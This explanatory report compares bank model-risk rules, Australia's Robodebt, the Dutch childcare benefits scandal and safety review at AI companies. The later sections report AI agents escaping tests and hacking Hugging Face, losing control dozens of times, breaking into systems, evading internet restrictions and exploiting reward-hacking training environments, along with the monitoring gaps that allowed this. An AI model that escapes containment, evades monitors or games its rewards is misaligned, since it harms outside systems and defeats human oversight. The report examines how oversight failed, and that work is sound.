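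The new text is narrower. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. A "model" is now a *complex* quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. It would presumably have covered Hagan's spreadsheets, because they applied statistical theory to market prices.

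Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. A machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default can therefore still be within it. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. An opinion article in American Banker objected that excluding these systems leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with AI agents.

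A reviewer in a dispute with a trading desk could at least cite SR 11-7, the 2011 text, and warn of trouble with the examiners. JPMorgan's reviewers gave way anyway, so it may matter little that supervisors won't criticise a bank for ignoring the new text. But if a desk now wants an AI agent to place trades by Friday, the reviewer has no equivalent federal text on model risk to cite.

The London Whale case gives some support to the agencies' new emphasis on the rigour of a review over the position of the risk function, because a group outside the CIO still approved a faulty model. But a rigorous review takes time, and in January 2012 the expiry of the bank's temporary limit determined the review's timetable.

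## Why did government debt and fraud systems keep running after internal warnings?

In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers warned their departments that the way they reclaimed benefits was probably unlawful, but officials carried on for years. In both countries someone had already counted on the recovered money, much as JPMorgan's trading unit had counted on a lower risk figure.

The Australian system, which the press called Robodebt, raised debts against welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. It automated simple arithmetic and used no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what happened from officials' emails and drafts. The Dutch system did use a machine-learning model, to select parents whose childcare benefits staff would check.

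### How averaging produces a false debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked these reports against the tax office's annual figures. The department spread each person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who couldn't received a demand for repayment.

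Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then stops work to study. Her income for the year is $26,000. From January to June she claims a student benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the department concludes that it overpaid her by $300 a fortnight and demands $3,900 that she does not owe.

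Another student might have earned $1,000 every fortnight all year and hidden it from January onwards. She would have the same yearly total but would really owe $3,900, so nobody could use that total alone to tell the two students apart.

A recipient quoted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student allowance, and the department averaged the wages over the whole year. Averaging causes the same problem for people with irregular hours. In 2014, around 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

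Human Services had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the errors were. Until then, the department had seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a steady income.

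The department later defended itself with a weaker statistic, that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. Both sides underestimated the errors, because a false demand for $3,900 would have counted among the 80%.

### The legal advice of 2014

The idea for Robodebt came from a compliance branch in Human Services, where staff were under growing pressure to check more claims. Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services had the expertise in policy and legislation. Neither of the two officials who developed the idea was a lawyer. In June 2014, branch staff wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", citing a section of the Social Security Act. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the inquiry called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section allowed a form of averaging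 only in specific circumstances.

Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised in November 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The wording was cautious, but a former Social Services director told the inquiry that the advice was "black and white", SBS reported. The legal magazine LSJ notes that there is no evidence anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time.

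Human Services learned of the objection in January 2015, when Social Services returned a draft brief for the minister with a list of its concerns. Three days later Human Services sent a new draft. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, had removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", along with any mention of a change in the law, but the plan was the same.

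Reviewers at Social Services found and reported the fault, but the department apparently had no veto, and its minister wanted the plan to go ahead. The inquiry concluded that Serena Wilson, one of the department's deputy secretaries, avoided asking too closely how Human Services would manage without averaging.

### What Cabinet approved

The minister was Scott Morrison, later prime minister, who had made clear he wanted savings from welfare. The brief he signed on 20 February 2015 projected 866,857 checks and about $1 billion in savings, according to the inquiry's findings, as reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Staff had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year by hand, so that many checks would have taken them more than 40 years. The savings depended on having the computer use an average where evidence was missing.

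The signed brief still said that the plan needed new legislation, although a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. The proposal that reached Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, no longer included the warning. It did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it.

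The committee had undisputed authority to refuse, but like the uninformed committee in Aghion and Tirole's model, it lacked information it needed to decide. Human Services only had to leave one fact out of the paper to put it in that position, and did not need to cut the committee's staff or time.

The inquiry concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the paper was misleading and stayed silent because the government could not achieve the savings without averaging. Campbell called it an oversight. The inquiry also thought Morrison, who had read the earlier warning, should have asked why it had disappeared. In 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that neither had engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison said in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) that this cleared him of misleading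 Cabinet.

The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the two departments prepared the proposal. The deception it found was between departments, at the stage before the proposal reached ministers.

### Bad news that went no further

Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015. About 60% of recipients never replied, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. That should have caused alarm, because the department would average the income of people who didn't reply. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but according to a November email, Withnell had stopped it from going to her. The inquiry could not tell whether she had heard the results in person or whether her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

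A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors in 2016 that the process could not collect enough information to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the inquiry found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

Meanwhile, the government had come to rely more heavily on the scheme. In December 2016 it announced further welfare measures whose savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the inquiry found that the focus on promised savings "meant that it was never an option to stop".

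That same month, public complaints intensified. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, made the process easier to use and had staff add a manual step before averaging, but left averaging in place. The inquiry accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision bound him, but said he could still have investigated the problem and taken it to a senior colleague. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

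### How the ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal departments and can start an inquiry without anyone's permission. He began one into Robodebt in early 2017. Formally, this was the most independent check the scheme had faced, since neither department appointed him or directed his work.

The ombudsman depended on the departments for documents. The inquiry found that Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When his office asked for legal advice in February, the department sent the 2014 advice with new advice that supported averaging. The inquiry found that the new advice was wrong and that officials had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

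The department also said that Human Services had revised its plan since 2014, so the old objection no longer applied. This was false. The department withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have exposed the falsehood because they described essentially the plan that Human Services went on to use. In April the ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the government could cite his report as an independent endorsement.

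The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman, and called her conduct serious corruption. It cleared a second Social Services official of the same allegation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that public servants have a legal duty to assist the ombudsman, and that the ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information and keep a log of what departments tell him.

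On 6 January 2017 the acting head of Human Services, Barry Jackson, asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department had never obtained any, though the scheme had been running for 18 months. The inquiry found that Campbell had work on his request stopped because she feared what the ombudsman might learn. When the department's lawyers examined the question, they could produce only "weak" and "unconvincing" arguments, but their chief counsel did not recommend outside advice in writing. The inquiry inferred that she knew the executives didn't want to hear it. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by Campbell or the chief counsel.

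*'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) takes its title from the inquiry's description of both legal teams. The lawyers' habit of leaving unwelcome advice in draft made matters worse, because everyone could then treat it as unfinished. The inquiry recommended that Social Services either complete a draft within three months or record why it had decided not to.

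An outside contractor had little more effect than the internal warnings. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with the scheme's practical problems and paid for a report, which turned out to be critical, but never took delivery of it. The inquiry blamed this on an instruction from Campbell. The anti-corruption commission later asked PwC for any record of such an instruction and received none.

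### What finally stopped Robodebt

Renee Leon, who succeeded Campbell as head of Human Services, questioned the scheme's lawfulness in 2018. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It also agreed to Federal Court orders in a case that legal aid lawyers had brought for a recipient. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and settled a class action.

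People disagree about who deserves credit for ending the Robodebt scheme. According to a statement on the Prime Minister of Australia's page *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it ended only after the court found it unlawful. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quotes the inquiry's finding that Leon was the first to take steps to end it. Both accounts may be right. Leon was willing to ask a question that her department had avoided, and the lawsuit meant that the government would soon have to answer it in public.

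A tribunal had heard challenges to individual Robodebt debts for years without hindering the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-instance tribunal decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and making sure that senior officials hear of them. Otherwise, a department that loses a case can cancel that debt and keep pursuing the others.

### Compensation and findings against officials

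The scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS, and the government then had to give the money back. The inquiry put the government's own costs at $971 million, so the scheme would have lost money even if every debt had been real.

Class-action members also received $112 million in compensation, an average of about $280 each. Money magazine calculated in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that 54% of them received less than $300 and a quarter received less than $50. After the inquiry found out what officials had known, lawyers reopened the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

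Officials faced milder consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's investigation, completed in 2024, led to fines and demotions but no dismissals. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the inquiry had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six, so a retired High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation that followed ended in March 2026 with the findings against Withnell and Wilson. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal court.

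### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 its benefits unit used a risk-scoring model to decide which applications to check by hand. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Nationality could decide whether staff checked a parent's application. Suppose staff check every application that scores above 0.80, and two parents send in forms that differ only in nationality. The Dutch parent scores 0.78 and the foreign parent 0.82, so staff check only the second. They will then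 find more mistakes among foreigners partly because they check more foreigners' forms, and those findings can become training data.

The score only selected people for checking. The decisions that followed ruined many families. Under an "all or nothing" reading of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid her own small share of the childcare bill could lose the entire benefit for the year. An unproven payment of €300 might lead to a demand for €10,000. A separate fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

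Money affected the checking more directly in the Netherlands than in Australia. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch benefits, the government expanded fraud control and required it to recover its own cost. A fraud team under this rule has to reclaim money to justify its existence. If it costs €1 million a year and correctly clears every parent it examines, it misses its target even though it has done its job.

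### The memo of March 2017

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits unit, reviewed the case of about 300 parents who had used one childcare agency. In March 2017 she told her managers in a memo that the unit had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in October 2020.

Unlike his Australian counterpart, the Dutch National Ombudsman judged the matter correctly at the time. In August 2017 he published a report on the same parents and called for compensation. But he could only recommend it, and most of the parents were still waiting two years later.

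The courts were slower to act, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing approach. It changed course in October 2019, after journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers had kept raising the issue. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020 and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), and warned that it could happen again.

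| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Cabinet, the responsible ministers and the head of Human Services | The responsible ministers, the benefits unit's managers and the Council of State |
| What they knew | Social Services had legal advice from 2014; Cabinet's paper left out averaging | Managers had Palmen's memo from March 2017; everyone could read the ombudsman's report from August 2017 |
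| Who depended on the savings | The government, for its budget plans | The fraud-control operation, which had to cover its own cost |
| What ended it | A court case and the Solicitor-General's advice, in 2019 | The Council of State's change of course in 2019, under pressure from the press and parliament |

In both countries, the people who knew most about the system could not stop it. It ended only when someone outside the departments, who had no budget savings to protect, made it impossible to avoid the question of whether it was legal.

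### Two Dutch cities that stopped

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of receiving money they were not entitled to. The city called people in for questioning if they had high scores. In April 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit, which checks the city's administration, published a critical review of the city's algorithms. The auditors warned that data such as a person's language skills could lead to biased results. The city stopped using the model that year.

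The Court of Audit could not order this, but it chose its own subjects. Dutch law gave it access to the city's records, so the welfare department did not decide which documents the auditors saw. The elected city council, not the officials under examination, appointed the auditors and approved their budget. The auditors could also publish their findings, which Palmen could not. Australia's ombudsman could start an inquiry and publish the result, but in 2017 he worked from a file that other people had put together.

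The comparison somewhat overstates the auditors' influence, because Rotterdam lost little by stopping use of its model. Its officials could still investigate fraud by other means, whereas the Australian government would have lost a large part of its forecast savings. The auditors also reviewed the model only after it had been in use for about four years.

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fairer model and tested it on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and it was biased against different groups from those its developers had tried to protect. The city ended the project. The officials who stopped it had planned the pilot as a genuine test and had not yet budgeted for any savings from the model. Robodebt's pilot also produced bad results, but Cabinet had approved the scheme before the pilot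 began.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia have a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that algorithms be published so independent experts could examine them. This is close to Rotterdam's arrangement. The body would also need access to the legal advice as well as the code, because Robodebt's arithmetic worked as its designers intended and a purely technical audit might have passed it.

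### Were savings targets the main cause?

The inquiry treated savings as central to its explanation. Holmes wrote of the lengths to which public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". But that phrase also describes deference to ministers, which is hard to separate from the pressure to save money. Officials who conceal a legal problem to please a minister who wants savings might do the same for a minister who wants something else.

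Legal error is a weaker explanation in Australia than in the Netherlands. The staff who proposed Robodebt misread the law in June 2014, but other officials had corrected the mistake by January 2015. After that, error can explain some people's conduct, but not the decision to remove the word "averaging" from the draft. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so an official who applied it could reasonably have thought it lawful, at least until Palmen's memo.

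Hostility to claimants probably made the savings look believable. If ministers assume that many recipients are cheating, a forecast of $1 billion in savings seems plausible, and large numbers of complaints seem like what cheats would say. The Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule. In the Netherlands, the requirement that fraud control pay for itself came after anger about the Bulgarian gangs. A savings target might have done much less harm without this hostility, for example if the people complaining had been surgeons or farmers.

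Savings targets were probably the main reason Robodebt got past its first reviewers, and fear of exposure then probably did more than the targets to keep it going. Up to the end of 2016, savings explain Australian officials' behaviour well, because the plan needed both averaging and speed, and new legislation would have put both at risk. They explain it less well from 2017. It became apparent that the scheme would never reach the promised savings, since officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts, yet it ran for almost three more years. By then officials had misled Cabinet's committee and the ombudsman, and ministers had defended the scheme on television and in the newspapers. The inquiry found that Tudge wanted partly to "save face".

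## Did safety review at AI companies hold when revenue and release dates were at stake?

Between 2022 and 2025, safety staff at some of the largest AI companies appear to have lost computing power, testing time and jobs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training, and OpenAI dropped a planned release, but several of these decisions came only after something had gone badly wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own posts, staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a lawsuit that no court has decided. No royal commission has read an AI company's emails, so nobody can trace a deleted warning through its drafts as the Robodebt inquiry did.

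### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. The team did research and didn't approve releases, so it wasn't strictly a reviewer. But it needed the same chips as the product teams, and the public promise of a fixed share seemed likely to protect its access to them.

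In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his staff had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

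The promise was also vague, because OpenAI didn't explain how it would calculate the share. Suppose it had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 400,000 a year later. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000 chips, which is 5% of the 2024 total. If OpenAI planned to give the team most of the promised chips in the fourth year, it could supply very few in the first and still claim to be keeping its word.

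Leike spoke on the record and was in a position to know about the chip shortage, though he left in open disagreement with the company. Only unnamed sources have described how large the shortage was. Nobody has published records of who got the chips instead, so it is an inference, if a fairly safe one, that they went to products because products earn money.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI's testers seem to have lost time as well. The company launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One unnamed employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Another said a week was enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged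 that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that some testers now had less than a week with a new OpenAI model, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. This is plausible for tests that a computer can score, but less so for faults that people find by experimenting. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, and a one-week test would probably have missed them.

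The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is fairly good, since the company disputed the significance of the change more than the length of the tests. The evidence for the motive is weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed people who blamed competition. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports a more direct charge in a lawsuit, where the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI placed profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o.

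In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the High category for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. Fortune described the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding, but this rivalry doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped a safeguard to win.

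### Closed teams at Microsoft and automated reviews at Meta

The best evidence on motive from these earlier years comes from Microsoft. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI rules, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

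While shrinking the team, a named executive said on the recording that the reason was pressure for speed. The recording is weaker evidence about why Microsoft closed the team five months later, during 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and said it was investing more in the work overall, but it lost many of the people who helped designers apply those rules.

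Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products, a change The Information reported and Meta confirmed. Few people lost their jobs, but the staff now worked for the people whose products they were supposed to question, like the five validators who reported to the head of product in the hospital example. Meta said the move was meant to spread responsible development more widely. That may be true, and nobody has shown that money was the reason.

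In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents about how Meta reviews changes to its apps for privacy and safety risks. Until then, product teams generally needed approval from human assessors before a launch. Under the new system, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an automated decision at once. Meta aimed to automate up to 90% of these reviews. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

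Automation could improve review if it left assessors more time for difficult cases. But the system relies on answers from the product team, which has a launch date to meet. If a team doesn't realise that its new chat feature appeals to 13-year-olds, it will unknowingly give a wrong answer and no assessor will check the feature. The evidence is good because reporters saw the documents and Meta confirmed part of the account. The documents describe faster launches as a benefit, but the link to revenue is an inference.

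### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

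The argument has some force. A careful company that stops for six months may lose its customers and its influence over the industry to a less careful one. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, so the promise was never as binding as many people thought. An honest policy may be better than a promise the company would break under pressure.

However, executives can make the same argument whenever the leading companies are close together, which is when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. Suppose a model needs safeguards that will take three months to build, and the nearest rival is two months behind. Under the old promise, a reviewer at Anthropic only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, executives can accept her finding and still cite the rival's progress, which they probably know much more about than she does, as a reason not to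 wait.

Anthropic published both versions of the policy, so the change is public. Its stated reason was competition, not revenue. The two are hard to separate at a company that needs customers to pay for its next model, but nobody has shown that Anthropic changed the policy to protect sales.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over that attack and other incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

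California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own rules and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

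California also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state counts 27 incidents that OpenAI had reported publicly by the time of the suit. The public can't judge how serious the other 50 or more were, because the total could include incidents less serious than a successful attack, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have seen.

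California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

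OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one in July (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI said in a statement that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

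The claim about monitoring is the best supported, because OpenAI has conceded part of it. According to NPR, the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run or internal use in which models had tools. OpenAI has therefore admitted to a gap in its monitoring, but not to deceiving anyone about it.

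The claim about growth is still an inference, but a trial could test it because each side can demand the other's documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process might produce a fuller account of what happened. A document showing that an executive refused a budget request for better monitoring, and why, would be much stronger evidence than a general description of the company's culture. If the two sides settle early, the public may never see such a document.

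The penalties California is seeking would not worry OpenAI by themselves. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's other demands matter more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

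California has a financial reason to go easy on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, which makes the suit a little more credible, although an elected official can also benefit from a well-publicised case.

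### Decisions that cost the companies time

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also made decisions that slowed their own work. Several concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Companies call the settings for these tasks "environments".

| Decision | What it held up | What came first | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (April) | Most new product features | Its security team's concern about growing risks | Company document |
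| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments (April) | About a month of changes | Faults found by its own checks | Company document |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced in August) | Two weeks of training, and longer for its largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, and early test results for Astra | Company document |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (announced in August) | Several weeks of some training | Break-ins by its own models, which it discovered after OpenAI's disclosure | Company document |
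| OpenAI stops tool-using work on its most capable models (September) | Training, tests and internal use | An internal alert about an agent that had reached the internet | Company report, as described in the press |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A release planned for October | Poor results in internal tests | Named witness |

The companies say little about who made these decisions. Anthropic writes that its security team directed the April effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the August pause to reporters, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the shelved release, but neither claimed to have made the decision alone. Altman or a stand-in decides on releases at OpenAI. Nobody has described an executive at either company who wanted to go ahead and lost the argument. The evidence therefore shows that the companies were willing to stop, but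 not that a reviewer could have forced them to.

### Anthropic's repairs in April

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring, staff were creating training environments faster than the company could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and the flags piled up. Some environments rewarded a model for cheating, for example by finding a way to score points without doing the task. In February, Anthropic had already thrown away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of this.

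So in April it froze changes to the environments for about a month. It rebuilt the process, required staff to get each repaired environment certified again, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. This is good evidence of review holding without an outside shock, since the break-ins by Anthropic's models came to light only in July. But the company admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for too long. It doesn't say whether those reviewers were rushed.

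The transfer of product engineers also started in early April. Gizmodo places it around the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer alongside the later pauses, which could make it look like a response to the summer's incidents. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

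That work cost Anthropic money, though the company has not said how much. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), 150 engineers cost about $19 million over three months, not counting sales lost to delayed features. The work also protected the company, because part of it was meant to stop thieves from copying its models, and a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger to others. A reviewer will find it easier to get resources to address a risk to the company's own property than one that falls mainly on outsiders.

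### The pauses after the July attack

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

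Astra, the model that might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, was not involved in the attack. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's framework had already committed it to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet OpenAI's post lists the attack first among the reasons for slowing down, and the earliest restrictions came before 7 August, when the company announced its concern about Astra. The attack clearly started the process. The framework's commitment may have made the pause longer or broader, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

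At least one smaller pause probably came before the attack became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the usual tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and developed new tests. The pause cost little revenue because no customer had the model.

OpenAI says the August changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though work on customer products continued. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being watched. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is a continuing expense that someone has to defend in every budget. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should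 give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

On 1 September OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release, 25 days after announcing that it might be Critical. It called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as its users intend. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their task, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack in simulations. The tests differed, so both results could be right, but together they suggest that OpenAI's evidence for clearing the model was less complete than it sounded.

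Anthropic's pauses that summer also followed an outside event, OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found that its models had broken into real computer systems. It then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models until they agreed to new precautions. Stopping those tests was sensible, since the break-ins had happened during outside testing. But the tests are also a check on the model, so pausing them protects the public only if the company doesn't release anything that still needs them.

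### A late stop in September

When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, new rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 20 September, soon after the rules were introduced, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped.

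If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about two hours too long. California cites the episode in its lawsuit and says nothing stopped the run automatically. A reviewer's reluctance to halt an expensive run could explain the delay, but so could a small weekend shift, since 20 September was a Sunday. There is no evidence that anyone was worried about the cost.

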